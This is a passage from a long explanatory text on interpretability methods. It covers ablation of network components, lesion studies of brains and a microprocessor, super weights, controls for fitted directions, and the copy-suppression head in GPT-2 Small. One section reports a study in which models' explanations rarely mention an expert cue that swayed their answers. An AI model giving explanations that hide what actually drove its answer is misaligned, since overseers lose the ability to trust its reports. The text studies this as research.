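| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | −1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Accuracy | | | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Zero and mean ablation each cut accuracy from 100% to 75% in both networks. Resampling gives 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 50% = 68.75% in both. A researcher who saw only these scores could not tell which neuron computed AND.

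B's h2 is the mirror image of its h1 and has the same three scores. A's h1, which counts the ones, has a mean of 1. Mean ablation again leaves accuracy at 75%, and resampling again gives 68.75%. With h1 set to zero, network A always answers 0, so its accuracy is 50%. The four neurons compute four different functions, but only zero ablation separates any of them. The 50% score shows that A's h1 matters more under zero ablation than the others do, but not that it counts the ones.

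The individual errors are more informative than the accuracy. Mean-ablating each of the four neurons causes a mistake on a different input: A's h1 on (0, 0), A's h2 on (1, 1), B's h1 on (1, 0) and B's h2 on (0, 1). Even so, many functions fit the errors. Of the 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the four inputs, eight give 1 on (1, 1), including AND, "copy a", "copy b" and "always 1". By the argument above, all eight fit the answers that network A gives before and after zero ablation of h2.

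This is not just a matter of inventing a convenient g′ on paper. A third network, with three neurons, also computes XOR:

Network C: h1 = ReLU(2a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), h3 = ReLU(a), y = h1 − 2·h2 − h3

Here h2 is again an AND, while h3 simply copies a. Zero-ablating or mean-ablating either neuron makes the network fail only on (1, 1). Resampling gives different averages, 68.75% for h2 and 75% for h3, which shows that the neurons differ but not which one copies a. To tell such neurons apart, a researcher can swap in values from chosen inputs and compare the network's answers with what each proposed function predicts.

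### Lesions in a microprocessor

Networks with two or three neurons are artificial. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether ablating every part of a large system would make its workings clear, using a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip, the MOS 6502, was the processor in the Apple I, and the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console used close variants of it. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, which made it possible to simulate all 3,510 of its transistors (the switches that make up the chip). Jonas and Kording treated the simulation as neuroscientists treat a brain, with the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours.

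One of their experiments was a lesion study, the neuroscientist's version of ablation. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. In the notation above, c was the constant "on".

| Result of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on any game | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
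| One game fails | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

In the last row, the lesion stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other two games alone, so the transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong and apparently for nothing else. Jonas and Kording describe this kind of finding as "grossly misleading", since it suggests that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. A game is a program stored in memory. The chip reads one instruction at a time, decodes it, and carries it out with general-purpose parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and adders, which sum them. A transistor in an adder does the same job whichever game is running. If only Donkey Kong needs it, that is probably because Donkey Kong's start-up code uses an operation, or a combination of numbers, that the other two games happen not to use before their first frame. A fourth game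 could easily need it too.

The first row is just as hard to interpret. A transistor can pass this test because it is normally on at the moments that matter, or because the games do not use it until later. Forcing transistors off, or running the games for longer, might give a different list.

Jonas and Kording concede that their choice of task was partly to blame. If they had been able to isolate a single function, perhaps by making the processor repeat one arithmetic operation at every step, the lesions could have produced more meaningful results. They also say a better theory would have helped, because anyone who knows that the chip contains adders can look for them.

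This substantial concession favours ablation in language models, because interpretability researchers write their own prompts and can make a task far narrower than starting a video game. IOI is much closer to a single operation than Donkey Kong is. However, a narrow task does not remove the problem. If the chip did nothing but add, a lesion could show that a transistor matters for addition, but an adder for single binary digits has two outputs. The sum digit is an XOR and the carry is an AND, and damage to the circuitry for either one can spoil the result. The XOR networks' task is already a single operation, and their ablation scores still fit several functions.

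Like lesions, correlations between a transistor's activity and the chip's output fell short. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, although they knew from the chip's design that none of the five they displayed had any direct role in setting it. By their standard, someone understands a part once they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for a synthetic part to replace it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which discusses the same microprocessor study, also requires the intervention to be minimal, because replacing the whole system with another that behaves in the desired way would not show that anyone had understood the original.

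### Gregory's radio and the lesion debate

In *The brain as an engineering problem* (1961), the psychologist Richard Gregory used the example of a radio to object to inferring a part's function from the effects of removing it. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but this does not mean that the part was there to suppress howling. In an interview recorded in 2006, *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, Gregory explained that the radio without the part is a different system, in which each remaining part works differently because its internal environment has changed.

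The formula for the effect has the same structure. Its second term, E[m(g(c, x))], describes how the rest of the model behaves when it receives c. In Gregory's example, this is the howl, which comes from the parts still in the radio. Gregory thought that neurologists often wrongly treated a symptom as something the missing part had been preventing. A researcher would make the same mistake with a language model by ablating a head, seeing the logit of a wrong answer rise, and concluding that the head suppresses that answer directly. GPT-5 described the S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit in this way, leaving out the Name Movers that these heads act through.

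A part can be necessary for a behaviour without producing it. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (Bassett and Bertolero, 2019) illustrates this with a dirt bike. When the chain breaks, the rear wheel stops, but the chain only transmits the force that the engine generates. Similarly, a brain region may be necessary because it lies upstream of the region that does the computation. In a neural network, an attention head that only carries information from one token to another can be as necessary as the head that works out the answer.

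Even a correct conclusion about necessity may explain very little. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), a fictional neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones that no longer display video properly all have damaged video cards. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but still has no idea how a video card works.

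Experiments on animals show how much the response of the remaining parts can affect the result. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but a permanent lesion of the same region causes only a temporary deficit. Their explanation is that sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. Spoofing, in which an unusual replacement value disturbs later components, can exaggerate the effect of an ablation for much the same reason.

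Lawrence Weiskrantz and other neuropsychologists defended lesion studies. The usual defence is that careful researchers compare tasks and lesions instead of interpreting one symptom in isolation. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesions and related techniques, sets out the standard pattern. In a dissociation, damage to one area impairs function A but not function B. In a double dissociation, there is also a second area where damage impairs B but not A. A double dissociation is stronger evidence because it is hard to explain by a difference in task difficulty or by an effect that any damage would have had.

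A double dissociation answers part of Gregory's objection. A howl that appears on every radio station is less informative than a fault that affects only one, and several such faults together can narrow down what a part might do. But a double dissociation is still a pattern of effects, each calculated with the same formula. In the microprocessor, a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders would be a perfect double dissociation, even though neither transistor has anything to do with either game in particular.

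The same failure has occurred in simulated brains. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) damaged elements of a model of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. They then applied the usual rules for inferring function from damage. Every rule, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. In related work, Young and colleagues modelled the brain's orienting systems, where real lesions have paradoxical effects. They again concluded that single and double dissociations are unreliable, but suggested that there are better methods for inferring function from lesions.

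### What a lesion does establish

A positive result rules out the hypothesis that the component is idle. If f were constant across the prompts, its mean and every resampled value would equal f(x), so the two terms in the formula would be the same. A real effect under mean or resample ablation therefore shows that the component's value varies across the prompts and that this variation affects the rest of the model. Under zero ablation, a real effect shows only that the value is nonzero on some prompt where this makes a difference. Correlations cannot establish that a component is not idle, as the transistors that tracked pixel brightness show.

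The best-known case in medicine is patient H.M., who was left with a severe inability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue on the inner side of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses the case to show the main strength of lesion evidence, which is that it connects a region causally to an ability. Brenda Milner and colleagues could infer that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring new memories, but not how it stores them.

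Lesion studies in patients also have a weakness that ablation lacks, because the patient may have had other damage beforehand, such as unnoticed small strokes. With ablation, a researcher can run the same weights on the same prompts with and without the component, so nothing else differs at the start of the comparison.

Some decisions need only this kind of knowledge. Before operating on a patient with epilepsy or a brain tumour, surgeons can stimulate a site on the cortex, which acts as a temporary lesion. If a symptom appears, they can avoid cutting there without a theory of what the site computes. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* points out two limits. Sparing the site does not guarantee that the patient will escape the symptom, because removing tissue elsewhere may also cause it. A doctor also cannot infer from a symptom which site is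 damaged. Damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, causes difficulty in producing speech, but a patient with that difficulty may instead have damage elsewhere in the same system.

Similar limits apply to networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a feature that is necessary under the tested conditions may not be necessary on other prompts, where another feature might compensate. Joshi and colleagues are cautious even about inferring where a behaviour is located from the effect of ablating a circuit, because edits elsewhere might change the behaviour too.

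Ablation becomes more useful once somebody has proposed a function. Bassett and Bertolero argue that lesion studies are most valuable when researchers design them to test an explanation they have already stated. Suppose someone claims that h2 in network A computes "a and not b". If so, the neuron is already 0 when both inputs are 1, and setting it to 0 should change nothing there. But doing so changes the network's answer from 0 to 1, which refutes the claim but is consistent with the rival claim that h2 copies a.

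## Checking that a component is necessary for the task in particular

A task score can fall after an ablation for reasons that have little to do with the task. If GPT-2 Small stops completing IOI prompts when a researcher ablates a component, it may also have stopped producing English. Before proposing a function for the component, the researcher needs to rule out at least four less informative explanations, more than one of which can apply at once.

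| Why the ablation hurts | Control | Sign that this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks use the component | Score the same ablation on other tasks | The other tasks suffer about as much |
| The component supplies a constant, or a scale for other values | Replace its output with its mean; hold layer normalisation at its intact scale | Most of the damage disappears |
| The component relays information that earlier components computed | Look for the same information in its input, and change it there | The input already contains it in the same form |
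| Removal pushes later layers into states they never normally meet | Use values from ordinary prompts; make edits of the same size elsewhere | The damage shrinks, or the other edits do as much |

### Super weights and massive activations

In the most extreme cases, the necessary component is a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero lowered mean accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.11% to 35.14%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered mean accuracy only to 69.22%.

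Removing the super weight damages the model's predictions generally. Across 500 varied prompts, it roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made a comma about ten times as likely. A narrower test could be misleading. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. A researcher who tried only prompts like this might conclude that the weight stores opposites.

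The weight is in the second matrix of an early MLP. It multiplies a neuron activation that is already large, which writes a very large value into one coordinate of the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described such values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 numbers in the stream for a short sentence, and the largest was about 10,000 times the median. These values occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, in coordinates 1415 and 2533. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in the same model writes to coordinate 2533.

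To find out what the massive activations contribute, Sun and colleagues set them first to zero and then to their means.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

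The models depend on these values being present but not on their varying, so the values carry almost no information about the prompt. The means came from general text, so the constant is not specific to one task's prompts.

The super weight does more than create this constant. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation, mean accuracy rose only to about 50%, which they report as recovering 42% of the loss. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven benchmark scores in the restored condition equal the intact model's to the second decimal, which is odd for a model whose perplexity was still 721. If those two scores are copying errors and the true scores had not recovered at all, the recovery would be about 26%. The weight also affects the same coordinate at every other token, which may account for some of the loss that remained.

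Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) replicated the basic result in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed the published super weights in five models, which raised perplexity at least several hundredfold in each. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights instead and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but this evidence is weak because Yu and colleagues identify super weights by the activation spikes they cause, not by their size.

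Researchers still disagree about what the constant is for. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces it to attention. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. Normalisation divides the first token's vector by its length, and because the massive values dominate that length, the result is nearly the same for every prompt. Many heads use this vector as a default place to attend, called an attention sink. To test whether sinks need massive activations, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design and 92 in one alternative, yet perplexity was 10.1 and 10.0 respectively, and sinks were almost equally common. Predicting text therefore does not require massive activations, even though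 a network trained with them collapses when they are removed.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that the sinks depend on the massive coordinates in some architectures but not in others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a rival explanation that ties massive activations to the flow of gradients during training. Knowing that a component supplies a constant therefore lets us reject a task-specific explanation of it, but does not explain the component.

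Larger units can behave the same way. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many alternative networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes the model produce repetitive, uninformative text.

### Double dissociation for circuits

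A researcher can test whether many tasks share a component by ablating it and measuring performance on several tasks. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to evaluating circuits, recommends a grid with one row per circuit and one column per task. The grid below uses invented necessity scores for IOI and for "greater-than", the task of completing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32.

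| Ablated part | IOI | Greater-than | Effect on own task ÷ effect on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Greater-than circuit | 0.05 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Component X, proposed for IOI | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.1 |

The top row alone shows a single dissociation. Adding the middle row makes it a double dissociation, because it shows that greater-than is not simply harder to disrupt than IOI. A researcher who tested only IOI would rank Component X first, because it is the most necessary of the three for IOI, even though it is the least specific to that task.

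The comparison task largely determines how demanding the test is. Greater-than has so little in common with IOI that almost any head that handles names will look specific to IOI. Prompts with a single name, which the model only has to copy, would be a stricter comparison for a head that supposedly rejects the repeated name. The ratio in the last column also becomes unstable when the effect on the other task is close to zero, so reporting the whole grid is safer.

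A component can fail this test and still have a definite function. The induction heads in the IOI circuit continue repeated sequences in many kinds of text, so ablating them should harm several tasks. That is a reason not to name them after IOI. Passing the test doesn't show what a component computes either, as with the transistors whose removal stopped only one video game.

### Permissive and instructive roles

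Neuroscientists call a factor permissive if a process needs it but its details do not determine the outcome, and instructive if its details do. The distinction is common in research on brain development, where a growing circuit may need its neurons to fire in a particular pattern or may only need them to fire. Experimenters test which is true by changing the pattern of activity while keeping the amount the same.

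The equivalent test in a network is to change the content of a component's output while keeping the output within its normal range. Massive activations are permissive by this standard. The position signal from the S-Inhibition heads is instructive, because reversing it made the model favour John, the specific error we would expect if later heads use the signal.

A head that only relays information can also have an instructive role, because altering what it passes on changes what later heads receive. To detect a relay, the researcher has to examine the head's input. If the input already contains the position of the first "John" in a form that later heads could use, the head is probably moving that information rather than computing it. The researcher can check by changing the position signal in the input and seeing whether the head's output changes to match.

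### Craver's mutual manipulability test

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver uses a test called mutual manipulability to distinguish the working parts of a mechanism from its background conditions. Changing a part must change the mechanism's behaviour, and changing the behaviour must change the part's activity. Ablation tests only the first requirement. Massive activations fail the second because they stay nearly the same whatever the model is doing.

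The simplest way to run the second half on a network is to compare a head's output on IOI prompts with its output on three-name prompts, where the task does not arise. *The Neuroscience Lens* proposes a more demanding version, in which researchers fine-tune the model until it can no longer do IOI and then check whether the Name Mover heads have lost their ability to copy. Only a loss of copying would be informative, since fine-tuning could suppress IOI through small changes near the output that leave those heads intact.

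The best-known objection comes from Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter, who argued in 2016 that nobody can intervene on a behaviour separately from its parts. The behaviour consists of what the parts do, so any intervention on it also directly changes at least one of them. The experiment then can't show that the behaviour made the difference to the part. Changing a prompt raises this problem in practice, because it alters activations throughout the network, including many that play no role in IOI.

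In a 2021 revision, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich recast the requirement so that a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. This is easier to test in a network, where a researcher can trace effects from the prompt to a head and from the head to the logits. But a component that only relays a signal easily meets this requirement, as the chain on Bassett and Bertolero's dirt bike would. Mutual manipulability therefore tests whether a component belongs to the mechanism but doesn't determine which step it carries out.

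### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

When the component is a direction in activation space, the researcher usually has to fit it to data, and the fitting procedure can create an effect by itself. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, built a control for this while studying how models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence reporting that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to pick that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the model still uses the cue internally when it explains itself. The main experiment had four steps:

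1. Run each question with the expert naming option X, then with the expert naming another wrong option, Y. Subtract the activations at the token where the model is about to answer.
2. Using four-fifths of the questions, fit one vector per option to these differences. The direction v for a swap from X to Y is the difference between their two vectors, scaled to length one.
3. On the remaining questions, ablate the direction by removing the part of the activation h that lies along it: h(new) = h − (h·v)v.
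4. With the answer held at X, measure how far the model's next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation move towards those it gives when the expert names Y. A score of 1 means as far as the real swap moves them.

The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This is tiny but clearly above zero. The fitted vectors also predicted the differences on unseen questions with an R² of 0.955, where 1 is perfect.

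Eftekharizadeh compared this effect with two controls. The first was a geometry-matched random direction, drawn to have the same statistical spread as the model's activations at that point. The real direction had a larger effect in all three runs. For the second, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each training question, then fitted and ablated a direction in the same way. The scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. At 70%, about 0.0020 of the 0.0028 does not depend on knowing which option the expert named, leaving only 0.0008 as possible evidence about the cue. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that the scrambled share be reliably below 50%, so the result failed.

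The geometry-matched control did not reveal this because its direction did not go through the fitting. That direction can reflect any variation in activations, including differences between questions. A scrambled direction is still a weighted combination of the measured differences between paired prompts. It probably retains whatever changes when the expert names a different option, regardless of which one, and removing that is enough to disturb the explanation. The weaker control looked even more convincing because ablating its random direction removed about 1.9 times as much of the activation as ablating the real one, yet had less effect. Ablating the scrambled direction removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as ablating the real one, so those edits were comparable in size.

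The scrambled control is imperfect because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish that the model uses the cue, since the model might use it through another direction or layer. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the edit replaced the cue signal instead of removing it. But the edit along the real direction was roughly three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the edit along the random one, which could explain its larger effect.

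The same reasoning applies to activation patching. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run, the explanation score moved by 0.194. Copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from patching in another run's activations, regardless of its cue.

### Clusters of heads against random sets

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ran a similar check on groups of heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu grouped heads that tended to focus their attention on the same prompts, without specifying any function, and zero-ablated the most promising cluster. The control was five random sets with the same number of heads. One of the scores was the loss, −ln p(right token), which rises when the model predicts worse. The comparison with the random sets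 was:

z = (cluster's effect − mean effect of the random sets) / (standard deviation of the random sets' effects)

| Model and text | Heads in cluster | Change in loss | Random sets (mean ± s.d.) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
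| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 |

Xu counts the first four clusters as passes, one of them weak. The z-scores require careful interpretation because each depends on the spread of only five random sets. OLMo's z of 36.4 corresponds to a smaller change in loss than its z of 1.8 does. The intact OLMo was also right only 1% of the time on the artificial sequences, so it had little ability to lose.

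On natural text, Xu's clustering at first found nothing in OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model. Xu then sorted the 2,000 prompts into four groups according to which experts the model had used, and repeated the clustering within each group. In one group of 637 prompts, the clusters agreed with an independent classification of the heads at 0.191, on a scale where chance is about 0 and perfect agreement is 1. Across ten random divisions of the prompts, the best agreement averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. The pattern was statistically real, but ablating the best cluster lowered the loss by 0.65 on the group where Xu had found it and by 1.25 on the other prompts. Both reductions were much larger than those from ablating random heads.

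A second score appears to point the other way. On the 637 prompts, the ablation lowered the right token's logit by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's stated criteria, although the paper describes it as the wrong direction for a circuit. The definition of the loss resolves the conflict:

loss = ln(sum of the exponentials of all logits) − logit(right token)

Cross-entropy loss is the log-sum-exp of all the logits minus the right token's logit, so if that logit fell by 1.52 and the loss still fell by 0.65, the log-sum-exp must have fallen by 2.17. The logits of competing tokens dropped even further than the right token's, and the right token became more probable on average. A raw logit is therefore a poor score by itself, which is why researchers prefer a logit difference. The same problem affects the Pythia result on natural text, where the right logit fell by 3.00 and the loss barely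 moved. Xu infers that later layers rebuilt the missing information, but this inference is weakened because a drop in all the logits together would produce the same numbers. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1% in that test, so the ablation did some damage.

The model doesn't need the heads in the OLMoE cluster for good predictions. Xu goes further and argues that a group of heads whose removal improves predictions can't be a real circuit, which is too strong. The Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit lower the model's score for the right answer, so ablating them should raise it, yet McDougall and colleagues found a definite function for one of them. Xu also used only zero ablation, and replacing the heads' outputs with something less disruptive than zeros might change the result.

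### A component that passes every control

Suppose a head passes all of these tests. Ablating it harms IOI but not single-name copying, even when the replacement values come from ordinary prompts. Ablating matched random heads does far less damage, and the head's output contains something that its input does not. The head might be detecting that a name has occurred twice, working out where it first appeared, or marking the name to avoid. All three fit the results, so the researcher has to examine what the head reads and writes to choose between them.

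## Working out what a necessary component does

A claim about what a head computes needs evidence for each part of the claim. One of the best-documented claims of this kind is about head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had identified it only as a Negative Name Mover, a head that lowers the correct name's logit on IOI prompts. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues proposed a function for it and checked the proposal against the head's weights and its behaviour on ordinary web text.

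### Copy suppression in head 10.7

They call the function copy suppression. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", it has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. At the token "and", head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes to the output in a way that lowers the logit of "love".

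Lowering a wrong token's logit makes every other token more probable. Suppose that without the head, the model would give "love" 40%, "war" 30% and everything else 30%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the probability of "love" falls to about 20% and that of "war" rises to about 40%.

The same steps explain the head's behaviour on IOI. The Name Movers predict "Mary", which is already in the prompt, so head 10.7 lowers its logit. Here the copied token is correct, so the head makes the model's prediction worse. Over general text, simple copying is wrong often enough that the head improves the model's predictions on average.

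An ablation told the researchers where to look. They mean-ablated the head's effect on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text that GPT-2 learned from, and sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect. These completions accounted for half of its total benefit. A completion counted as copy suppression if a token from the text met three conditions:

- It was among the model's ten most confident predictions at the point where the head reads the stream.
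- It was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

All three conditions held in 80% of the sample. In one example, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head suppressed the prediction of another "Adobe", and the right word was "passwords". For the first condition, McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last.

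### Evidence from the weights

The sampled completions are ones where the head matters most, so the head could still be doing something else on other text. With the weights, McDougall and colleagues could check the claim for every token in the vocabulary. They began with the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes once it attends to a token:

OV table = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

W_E contains the vector for each token, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The calculation includes MLP₀ because its output serves as the effective version of the token for later layers, which may partly explain why ablating that layer is so damaging on IOI. Column i of the table lists the change in every logit when the head attends to token i. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the entry for token i should be among the most negative in the column.

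The token's own entry was among the ten most negative for 84.7% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.9%. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an entry would be in the lowest ten by chance 0.02% of the time. The table describes the case where the head attends to a single token and that position holds information only about that token, which never quite happens in practice. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

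The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the corresponding table is:

QK table = W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

Each row now stands for a token that the model is about to predict, and each column for a token earlier in the text. In 95.7% of rows, the largest entry was in the column for the same token. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that simply matched similar vectors might do equally well. When the researchers replaced the predicted token in the query with an ordinary input token, the match became much weaker. This is good evidence that the head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is predicting, rather than copies of the current token.

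### An ablation that keeps only the claimed mechanism

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from head 10.7 except the mechanism they had described. If the description is complete, the model's predictions should barely change. (Causal scrubbing, a more general test of functional claims, relies on similar reasoning.)

The ablation restricts the head's attention-weighted sum of token vectors in two ways:

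- **What the head writes (OV).** The researchers project each token's vector onto that token's own unembedding direction and keep the result only if it is negative. The head can then push down the token it attends to, but it can't write anything in other directions.
- **Where the head reads (QK).** They replace the vectors from all tokens with their means, except for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model is predicting most strongly at that position.

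On "All's fair in love and", the head's push against "love" survives and averages replace the rest. The score compares this edit with a mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect on the output:

effect explained = 1 − D(kept mechanism) / D(mean ablation)

Each D is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, averaged over OpenWebText. A score of 1 means the kept mechanism reproduces the head exactly, and 0 means it does no better than removing the head. For example, invented divergences of 0.00231 and 0.01 would give 1 − 0.231 = 0.769, the score McDougall and colleagues obtained.

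| Part of the head restricted | Effect explained | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|
| What it writes | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Where it reads | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 76.9% | 23.1% |

The two losses nearly add up to the combined loss, and about four-fifths of the total comes from restricting what the head writes. So the head must write something besides the suppression of the attended token. The account explained more, 88.1%, in the 1% of completions where mean-ablating the head had the largest effect.

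The 76.9% figure means that 23.1% of the KL divergence remains. For small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change in the logits, so the typical logit error is still about 48% (the square root of 0.231) of the error from removing the head altogether. The account captures the head's main role, but a replacement built from it would still differ noticeably from the original.

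The claim about where the head reads was also tested less strictly than the claim about what it writes. The ablation selects which tokens' vectors survive but keeps the head's own attention weights for those tokens, so it doesn't test whether the account can predict how strongly the head attends. A stricter version that rebuilt the head's queries from unembedding vectors explained less. The 95.2% result therefore shows that the head works almost entirely through tokens that the model is already predicting, but it is much weaker evidence about how the head recognises them.

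McDougall and colleagues write that they cannot say precisely when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be in a given context. They also don't know why models form heads that do this. They found copy suppression in models trained without dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training), so dropout cannot be the whole reason.

### A prediction about self-repair

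A claim about what a component does should also predict the results of experiments that were not used to form it. If the account of head 10.7 is right, ablating the Name Movers should shrink the head's negative contribution on IOI, and this reduction should account for a measurable part of the self-repair on that task.

McDougall and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers and measured each later component's contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). A component's share of the self-repair is:

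share = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later components)

A head whose contribution goes from −2 to −0.5 adds 1.5 to the repair, even though it never favours the right name. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39% of the repair. Almost all of this is copy suppression, since on IOI the Name Movers entirely determine the negative heads' behaviour.

Much of the remaining repair comes from the backup heads, which copy suppression does not explain. The experiments also raised a difficulty for the account of head 10.7. The unembedding direction for "Mary" had little effect on self-repair, although one would expect the Name Movers' prediction of "Mary" to reach later heads mainly along that direction. The prediction must reach them largely in some other form, which probably also explains why the stricter test of the head's queries did badly.

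### Describing a neuron by what activates it

Explaining what head 10.7 does took a team of researchers a whole paper. GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, has 307,200 neurons, so researchers usually use a quicker method for neurons. They collect the passages on which a neuron is most active and ask a person or a language model to briefly describe what the passages share, such as "names of US states".

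Researchers score a description by giving it to a second language model, which uses it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new text. They then compare the predictions with the real activations, often by correlation. Suppose the predictions for six tokens are 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the real values are 0, 0, 0, 6, 9 and 9. The correlation is high, at 0.86, even though the description missed one of the three tokens that activated the neuron. In a longer text where such misses were rare, they would barely lower the score.

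*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied set of tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which a judge model then had to use.

| Test | What the judge does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
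| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token, where the neuron is highly active | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron |
| Writing | Composes text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

Detection is the easiest of these, because random text rarely contains anything that resembles a neuron's trigger. The 95% also depends on how often the neuron fires. If the neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the neuron fires, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every firing it catches. A harder test would use near misses, such as Canadian provinces for a neuron that supposedly responds to US states.

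Simulation comes closer to the mechanism-preserving ablation of head 10.7, because it measures how much of the component's effect the description can restore. The comparison covers the neuron's strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this choice by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on every run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

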